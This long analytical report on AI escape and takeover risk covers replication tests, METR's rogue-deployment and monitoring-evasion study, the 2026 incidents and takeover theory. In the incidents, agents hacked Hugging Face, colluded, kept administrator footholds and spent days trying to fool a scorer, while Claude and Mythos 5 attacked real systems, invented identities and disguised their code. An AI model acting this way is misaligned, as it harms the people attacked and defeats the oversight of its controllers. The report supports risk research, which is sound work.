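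According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 groups. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 percent. The leading models did best at simplified versions of the early tasks, which were obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep their access. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed at replication in the real world, and it had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

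RepliBench tests skills separately, so a score of 60 percent does not mean that a model has a 60 percent chance of replicating. A model might be good at each task but lose track of what it was doing when performing them in sequence, or leave traces at one step that lead to its discovery at a later one. UK AISI treats failure on these tasks as more informative than success, because a model that can't perform them separately probably can't replicate.

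The length of tasks that models can complete is a second, rougher indication of whether they could escape. *The AI Risk Spectrum* estimated that autonomous replication would require completing tasks that take a skilled person weeks. In 2025 GPT-5 had an even chance of completing a software task that took a person 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and found that the figure on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate models would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in less than six months. However, the tasks have checkable answers and no opponent trying to stop the model, so they are better evidence about the middle stages of an escape than about the last.

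### Tests that join the stages

In 2026 researchers began to test several stages of an escape in one continuous run. Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, instructed agents to break into a computer on an isolated network and install a working copy of a model there. The targets were deliberately easy, each with one simple weakness and no defences. The researchers tested four versions of Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models, and left out the runs in which a model refused the task.

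| Open-weight model | Runs counted | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

Every model took control of targets much more often than it produced a working copy. Qwen3.6-35B was the best at breaking in but produced fewer working copies than the smaller Qwen3.6-27B. Skill at breaking in therefore did not reliably predict skill at producing a copy, even with nobody defending the target.

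Both the Claude and GPT families had improved quickly, but of the commercial models tested, only Claude Opus 4.6 beat the best Qwen model. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of its counted runs, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent. GPT-5 succeeded in none and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent, the same as Qwen3.6-27B. However, the commercial models were copying Qwen's weights while their own stayed on their developers' servers, so the test did not show that Claude or GPT could exfiltrate itself.

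Counting refusals as failures changes some of the figures considerably. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and including those runs lowers its success rate from 33 to 15 percent. Air and colleagues were right to leave them out of a measure of capability, because refusal is a matter of propensity, but a prediction of how often the model would comply with such an instruction would have to include them.

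Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave one instruction to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on the first of four machines spread over three continents. The agent installed a copy on the second machine, that copy installed another on the third, and the copy on the third installed one on the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the process. They had rented the machines themselves, and nobody was trying to interrupt the copying. The test combined entry, copying and running, but left out the last two stages.

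Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) went further towards the fourth stage in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, but the worm in this study used an open-weight language model to work out a new approach for each machine. It ran the model on powerful machines it had taken over, so an attacker would not have had to pay for computing. In 15 runs of seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 percent. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

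The worm succeeded partly because Guan and colleagues wrote a harness, software that divided the language model's work into phases, preserved what the model had discovered and supplied information it lacked. They argue that earlier tests underestimated small models by omitting this kind of support. Any claim about a model's capability to escape therefore depends on the harness, since the same weights may fail with one and succeed with another.

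*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the experiment as better evidence that the worm could adapt than that it could operate unnoticed. Guan and colleagues deliberately made the network vulnerable, and the worm ran there for a week with no defenders, so the experiment does not show that it could survive a determined search. They also avoided improving the worm's ability to hide, so the result may understate what a malicious version could do. Ordinary measures, such as repairing known weaknesses and isolating machines, would still interrupt its spread.

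In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman suggested that small models might be only months away from being able to spread across cheap devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A population of such models would have no central point to switch off, though it might take days to double. In one experiment, the researchers divided a model with 26 billion parameters among 15 television boxes. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes.

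In another experiment, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed the copying cycle on a network of eight simulated devices, reaching all eight in four of five trials. The devices required no login. They were too small to run the model that directed the copying, so it ran on a separate server. The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency.

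Kurtzer is right that a model running elsewhere had not replicated itself on those devices. But Zhou and Freeman disclosed this and called the result an upper bound on real-world success. Their forecast assumes that small models will keep improving at their past rate and match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, which they consider a rough estimate. The complaint about agency is about what models tend to do, so it doesn't count against a claim about what such models could do if someone directed them to do it.

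Few tests involve any threat of shutdown. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one in which an automated process periodically removes running services to free up resources, to see whether an agent replicates itself in response. This test is closer to the fifth stage than one on an undisturbed network. But a process that runs on a schedule is much easier to evade than a security team that investigates, learns and changes its methods.

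### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considers whether AI agents could start a rogue deployment at the companies that build them, and whether such a deployment could withstand security and monitoring. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

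According to 80,000 Hours, an agent could use roughly the computing power available to the employee it was working for, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude and looking for weaknesses in the company's monitoring. Rein found a weakness that could be used to run about one copy of an existing frontier model, and estimated that a misaligned model taking rogue actions would be caught within days or, at most, weeks.

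The most likely motive was also a modest one, to finish a task or appear to have finished it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to do this when they faced hard tasks. An agent might want more computing power for the same reason. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

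METR found that the agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents had enough technical skill to complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

The models judged strategies poorly even when someone else had supplied them. Rein wrote 32 strategies for defeating Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at identifying which ones were. When agents attempted sabotage, they made obvious mistakes, such as giving incoherent justifications. 80,000 Hours points out that a long-running rogue deployment would also have to keep logs, billing records and other evidence consistent, and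 any one of these could expose it.

Making money was another difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could, and over four runs it made nothing. In a separate experiment by Andon Labs, an AI in charge of a San Francisco shop ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom, then listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling errors also closed the shop for three days. An agent with stolen computing power wouldn't need to run a shop, but it would still have to manage its own operations for a long time without anyone to correct its mistakes.

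According to METR, performance is uneven because agents do well when they can make many small attempts and get quick feedback on each. Breaking into a test machine can meet these conditions, since a failed attempt has few consequences and the agent soon finds out whether it worked. An agent hiding from investigators, however, may get no sign that it has aroused suspicion until someone switches it off, when it can no longer use the lesson. Getting better at breaking into machines may therefore do little to help an agent stay hidden, although companies are trying hard to improve the judgement and long-range planning that would help with both.

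METR acknowledges that its findings are limited because companies could withdraw without anyone outside knowing and could redact private information. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, but it stands by its conclusions. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary, METR excluded "indirect undermining of human control" from its scope. The automated researcher in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* might be an example, because it could influence its successors without running any hidden agents. A company could therefore be safe from robust rogue deployments and still be losing control in another way.

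The evidence is also nine months old, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust over the following months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but as of early December it does not appear to have published a second report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers only one company and examines how much AI is speeding up research there. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

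Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Ajeya Cotra has tried to measure this herself, as co-lead of the Frontier Risk Report with Hjalmar Wijk.

The best available evidence suggests that in early 2026 agents could plausibly start an escape but could not sustain a large one against people determined to end it. Tests since then have mostly measured the ability to start one. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the gap between the two abilities may have narrowed, but a higher success rate at copying a model onto an undefended machine would not show this.

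## The containment failures of 2026

In the replication tests, researchers owned or rented every machine that the agents attacked. But in cybersecurity evaluations run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI in 2026, agents got into the systems of real organisations whose staff did not know that a test was under way. The evaluations measured how well models could carry out cyberattacks, so all three evaluators had switched off the filters that normally block such work.

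Nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone outside the exercise, whereas in an earlier test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was told to try to escape. A test like that can show whether a model is able to escape, but not how likely it is to try without being told to. The incidents of 2026 are evidence about both. They show that an agent could break into a company, but not whether it could have done anything worse, because it may have had no reason to try.

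### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to attack a particular program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Many of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified weakness gives no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. About 95 percent of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

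OpenAI had tried to keep the agents isolated from each other and the internet, but they all got software from one shared service. On July 8 an agent with an impossible task used that service to post a message asking for help, and others soon found it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, working for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what followed (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). By July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned work, put holds on risky plans and recruited volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' own tasks.

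The agents were trying to get a passing score, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without using the specified weakness. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They therefore spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed at once with the flags they already had.

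From July 11 to 13, about 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues, who had records of the actions and reasoning of about 1,300 agents, think the main motive was to find clues about the scorer. The agents ran code on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service and gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters. They took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. They went from a single unit to high-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

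Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, by the security think tank IST, reports that Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the intrusion, which it disclosed on July 16. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised whose agents they were. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI realised that the agents were its own only on July 20, after an alert about further activity on its own network.

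Warning signs had been appearing for two months. In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27 a security alert led staff to similar activity, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents overloaded the shared service, and investigators found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages, and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the messages were.

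### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Claude's instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online by mistake.

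In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7's task was to attack an invented company whose name happened to match a real company's web address. It attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. It needed an email address to open an account there, and it thought it needed a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number in several ways, then eventually found a free email provider. The software was public for about an hour before the registry's automated security systems removed it. In that time it ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the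 company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong if this were the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the setting was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

In the sixth run, an unreleased research model failed to reach the fictional target, then scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own when it worked out that the application was real. Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best, but three incidents in different settings are too few to establish a trend.

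Nobody noticed any of this at the time. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had detected an intrusion.

### Harmful action without an escape

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

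Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort between July 25 and 28, in which a Mythos 5 agent, still trying to solve the challenge, attempted to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

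Another member of the public was suspicious of the code and ran it inside an isolated container, a kind of sandbox. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which draws on AISI's technical report, reports that Mythos 5 briefly gained full control inside the container, tried to secure lasting access and watched for login details. It obtained none, and AISI found no evidence that it got out. Mythos 5 had attacked this person over an internet connection that its testers had given it, and the person's container is the only sandbox it is known to have attacked from within.

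AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no resulting real-world harm. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but in others it misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI cannot be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

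### Copies, footholds and power

An incident would be closer to a lasting escape or a takeover if the AI copied a model's weights, tried to keep unauthorised access to a system, or sought power that its task did not require.

| Incident | Boundary | Copied weights | Tried to persist | Sought power beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke out of the sandbox | None reported | Yes | Sought broad access, apparently to get a passing score |
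| Anthropic | None in place | No | None reported | No evidence of a goal of its own |
| AISI | Internet open, sandbox intact | None reported | Yes, in a stranger's container | None reported beyond attempts to solve the challenge |

Only Anthropic expressly denies that a model copied itself out of containment. OpenAI and Wijk et al. describe stolen credentials, data and code in some detail without mentioning stolen weights, but this omission is weaker evidence than a denial would be.

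OpenAI's agents kept footholds, including administrator accounts they created for themselves. On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Staff removed 22 of the administrator accounts the next day. At AISI, one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. A project could therefore outlast the agents that began it, even though no model had moved to another computer.

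However, this kind of persistence depends on the developer continuing to run agents. Early on July 12, a large share of OpenAI's agents stopped at about the same time, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them but do not know what it was. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. A population of agents with copies on other people's machines would have been much harder to stop by accident.

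Whether OpenAI's agents sought power depends partly on how power-seeking is defined. The investigators analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. They classed 97 as interested in the scorer, but they also classed 66 as interested more broadly in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Cotra says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that she finds this more worrying than earlier cheating, in which an agent typically had a narrow idea of how a particular step would help it. These agents were collecting general-purpose access in case it proved useful. They wanted it to pass a test, but an agent with a worse aim would want much the same access.

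The classification calls for some caution because the records were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They saw no sign that it had lied, but they could not rule it out.

### Why the damage was limited

Judged only by what happened, the incidents show the capabilities separately. OpenAI's agents escaped but caused neither a catastrophe nor a takeover. AISI's agents acted harmfully without escaping, although the harm they attempted was far from catastrophic. The Anthropic incidents don't test the ability to escape, because Claude only had to use a connection that was already open.

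Some of the same models, though, were involved in more than one incident. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and about two weeks later it misbehaved in AISI's test without trying to break out. Mythos 5 launched attacks on the live internet in both the Anthropic and the AISI evaluations. Much of the difference between the incidents therefore comes from the access testers gave the models, deliberately or not, and is weak evidence of which models could escape.

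The limited damage gives some support to the view that an AI could have one of these capabilities without the others. Hundreds of agents had days of internet access and deep access to another company's systems, and they obtained credentials, some data and four code repositories. Even complete control of Hugging Face would not have given them a way to kill millions of people. The agents were also poor strategists. They put days of work into defeating a check that did not exist, and some made confident but wrong predictions about when their containers would reset. METR had also found in early 2026 that agents were much better at technical work than at strategy. If that pattern holds, AIs could become able to escape containment well before they are able to do much after escaping.

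The difficulty with this argument is that none of the agents seems to have been trying to cause a catastrophe or take lasting control of anything. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer and seldom reasoned about deceiving people. At least 96 of the agents' records contained commands they had disguised as other commands, mostly as small experiments. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) argues that the agents could easily have concealed much more if they had been trying to fool human investigators. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra calls the agents' lack of interest in humans perhaps the most important mitigating factor.

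Some of the agents also chose not to do things they might have been able to do. One gained access to email credentials and asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. In AISI's test later that month, Mythos 5 showed that an agent willing to use social engineering could invent several people and use them to pressure a stranger. Such restraint was rare among OpenAI's agents. Most recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

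An experiment by OpenAI shows how much an agent's behaviour can change without retraining. After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym again with the instructions and supporting software that it uses in its products. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise could fall to less than one percent of its previous level, though the models presumably kept the ability to attack. If changes to instructions and software can suppress the use of an ability this much, the absence of worse behaviour in July is only weak evidence that the agents were incapable of it, and no evidence that they were capable. The scope that OpenAI agreed with the investigators did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

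Human vigilance also limited the damage in some cases. It mattered most in AISI's case, where a maintainer rejected the malicious code and a suspicious stranger opened it in isolation. AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow, because the outcome depended on careful people rather than on a technical barrier that would also stop a more capable agent. Hugging Face's defences helped to end the July attack. But nobody noticed anything in the Anthropic runs for up to three months, so vigilance does not explain why the damage there was small. The more likely explanation is that Claude was only trying to capture a flag and had no use for anything else.

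METR had earlier found that agents could start a rogue deployment but could not keep it going through a high-priority effort to shut it down. The episode at OpenAI is consistent with that finding but hardly tests it, because the agents were not trying to survive a shutdown. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, its staff removed the agents' accounts and message boards within hours. By July 23 they believed they had shut down every model in the research model's family, but on July 29 they found another version still running. The earlier months are less reassuring, because agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and although several people saw some of the activity, its seriousness became clear only after a break-in at another company.

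*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* draws the most alarming conclusion. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the takeover Cotra has in mind, a hidden group of agents inside an AI company would recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, until the company, and eventually governments and armies, depended on systems the group controlled. In August 2026 Cotra expected that agents would probably be able to establish such a group within six months.

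One reader replied with a list of ways an AI might take over, including a coup by robots and threats to use biological or nuclear weapons, and doubted that most would be available so soon. Another noted that Cotra's forecast of six months covers only the first step, the hidden deployment. Cotra's estimate of "more than 50%" is also mainly a judgement about the agents' inclinations: how many cooperated, how long they pursued a forbidden goal and how readily they deceived. Agents could go the rest of the way on all of these measures and still be unable to run a company without its staff, let alone hold power against a government trying to take it back.

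## The capability to take and keep global control

How capable an AI would have to be to take over the world depends on who would resist it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An AI could therefore lose its decisive strategic advantage without getting any weaker, if governments or rival AIs caught up with it.

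Bostrom also lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains that an AI has one of these only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI that could outwit any single security team would not have the hacking superpower if all the world's security teams together, using their own AIs, could keep it out.

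### Winning power and keeping it

Bostrom's other threshold, the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", is about what an actor could do without opposition. He calls an agent, or a group acting as one, a singleton if it has no opponents. A wise singleton is also patient and alert to existential risks. A set of capabilities passes the threshold if a wise singleton with those capabilities could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. Bostrom thinks this threshold is low, and that human intelligence already passes it. If so, division and impatience hold humanity back more than a lack of ability does.

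Together, the thresholds separate winning power from keeping it. An AI wins power by defeating everyone who resists. To keep power, it has to manage the world's affairs for a very long time and stop new opponents from arising. The wise-singleton threshold covers only the management, because it assumes there are no opponents. If Bostrom is right that this threshold is low, most of the difficulty of lasting control is in defeating opponents and preventing new ones.

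Ruling the world is harder than destroying it, partly because a ruler has to survive every year, while an attack has to succeed only once. If an AI had a 99 percent chance of surviving each year's revolts, rivals and accidents, its chance of ruling for a century would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The yearly risk would probably fall as the AI disarmed its opponents, but the AI would first have to survive the dangerous early years. The EA Forum entry suggests that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because it may require a position that no existing or future attack could overturn.

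The atomic bomb illustrates the difference between causing a catastrophe and taking global control. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, a post by KatjaGrace (2014) on Bostrom's chapter about decisive strategic advantage, one reader argued that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by using its first few bombs on Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The bombing would have been a catastrophe either way, but it would have led to global control only if the first reader was right.

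KatjaGrace added that even if the United States had won, no small group within the project could easily have taken that power for itself. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar point in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. The physicist Leo Szilard saw in 1939 that a fission bomb was possible, but building one took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman decided how to use it. If an AI invented a superweapon, somebody else might likewise end up controlling it.

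### Strategy, numbers and a head start

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025) proposes that people worried about takeover should watch for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of the best chief executives, military officers and statesmen, such as predicting what individuals and groups will do, persuading them, building coalitions, and carrying out plans over years while adjusting to events.

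An agent could have these skills and be poor at much else, because it could pay or persuade people to do what it can't, such as solving a Rubik's Cube. The post argues that existential risks from AI agents will not arrive before agents match humans at strategy, but probably will soon after. It allows that an AI might improve itself very quickly without becoming a superhuman strategist, because it would get little practice with real people, though the author finds this implausible. METR found that agents were far better at technical work than at strategy, which suggests that strategic ability could lag behind technical ability.

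Critics doubt that superior intelligence brings power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, asks whether a superintelligent computer might be to humans what an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant has a far larger and more complex brain than a mouse, but it doesn't rule over mice. Lee argues that a modern person sent back 100,000 years could not dominate a Neanderthal tribe, even with expert knowledge of weapons, because making a gun takes a whole society's tools.

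These objections count against the idea that an AI would become powerful merely by being clever. They count less against the idea of a strategically superhuman agent, which by definition is good at getting what it needs from people. It remains uncertain whether an AI could become such an agent. Lee doubts that it could inspire enough loyalty in conspirators for them to keep a secret from their friends and families for months or years. By the post's own account, its threshold is about as vague as "artificial general intelligence", so it would be hard to say when an AI had crossed it.

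Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022, on the blog Cold Takes, that AIs no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task that a person could do from a computer at home. Training it takes 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. If its developer spent as much computing power on running copies as on training, the copies would have a total running time of

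10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one.

The figures, adapted from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, are very uncertain. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, there would be only about 3 million of them. Some readers asked how a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run so many copies. Karnofsky replied that a developer that had raised that much for a speculative project could probably raise at least as much again once the project had worked.

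A more important assumption is that the AIs would act together. Karnofsky stipulates this to ask what would happen next, and one reader objected that even a small difference in goals might break up an alliance between powerful AIs. However, a large population of AIs may contain few distinct minds. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes a future in which up to five companies each run a million copies of their few smartest AIs, so that about ten minds decide almost everything. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that copies of one model can cooperate, but those agents were only trying to pass a test, while an alliance to rule the world would have to survive disagreements about what to do with it.

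The copies would also begin inside data centres that people could switch off. Karnofsky thinks they would need a "headquarters", a property where they could run safely while they gained strength. They might get one by recruiting human allies, deceiving the company that ran them or making a deal with a government. This is the weakest part of the argument, because it rests on the expectation that such a large population would find some way to get a headquarters. The argument is also mainly about taking control. Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and does not examine how long they could keep that power.

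A technological lead might make up for a lack of numbers. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, the Germany of 1939 would have been a strong favourite against all the armies of 1910. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution, the necessary lead would shrink from 30 years to between about four months and three years. Technology companies often have leads of that length. A company that kept its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones could stay ahead without outpacing the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project would become able to take over in this way at 30 percent or more.

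Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a company has 60 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 20 ideas a year, the company is three years ahead. If everyone then works ten times faster, the rivals will find those 60 ideas in less than four months. To remain three years ahead, the company would need 600 ideas that its rivals lack.

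Kokotajlo still thinks that a short lead would be enough for a takeover and that such leads are common. But he now sees a strong automatic force that shortens leads as progress speeds up, making it harder to keep one long enough to use it. A company might overcome this force if it produced a large share of the progress itself. The review suggests that 30 percent of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough.

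Small forces have sometimes conquered large ones with other people's help. In the *Superintelligence 7* discussion, readers argued over Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Sceptics pointed out that the Spaniards had help from epidemics and large numbers of local rebels. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which was taking the AI's advice. The precedent is better evidence that a small force can win power than that it can keep it, because Spain held its conquests by sending officials, soldiers and settlers for generations.

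### Rival states and rival AIs

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage that a state might gain from AI. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape nuclear retaliation, leaving its rivals at its mercy. Only a strategic monopoly comes close to a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that could win every conventional war might still be unable to rule a country that could retaliate by destroying its data centres.

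Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that seems close to giving its owner a strategic monopoly. The owner could use the AI to dominate them, or could lose control of it, and the AI itself might then threaten them. Rivals could begin with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres. Building a data centre deep underground would protect it from missiles, but construction could take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

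This kind of deterrence works best against a conspicuous national project. Saboteurs need to know that the project exists and where it is, and to believe in the danger before it is too late. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but not copies of an AI scattered among ordinary business computers. The paper expresses more confidence that states could stop a dangerous AI from being built than that anyone could deal with one already at large. It warns that "there may be no wrestling back control" after a single powerful AI gets loose.

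An AI seeking global control would also face other AIs. Lee expects billions of them to exist eventually, with many different goals, so the first superintelligent AI would have no clear path to power. The researcher Stephen Omohundro suggested in 2007 that people might be unable to monitor AIs that think faster than they do, but that AIs could monitor each other. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AIs won't protect people if the AIs have more in common with each other than with us and are willing to cooperate. A division among AIs would help people most if it came early, while there was still time to react to the fighting, because later humans might have almost no influence on the outcome.

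Getting rich would not be enough to overcome this opposition. According to a rough estimate in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this too high, because a would-be ruler could steal wealth instead of producing it, and wouldn't need half the economy if it controlled the right part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest share of the world's output. Christiano also thought a dominant company would be more likely to lose its assets to force than to get away with stealing the world's.

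### An AI population that could survive without people

An AI that had defeated its opponents would still need electricity. In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), a post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a milestone based on this need, the creation of a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

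Such a population would need robots to repair the power supply, the data centres and each other, and to replace whatever wore out. The AIs could run more copies for a while by improving their own software, but they would eventually need more hardware. They would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up buildings and power stations. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out, cope with any heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would require scientific knowledge well beyond what humans now have.

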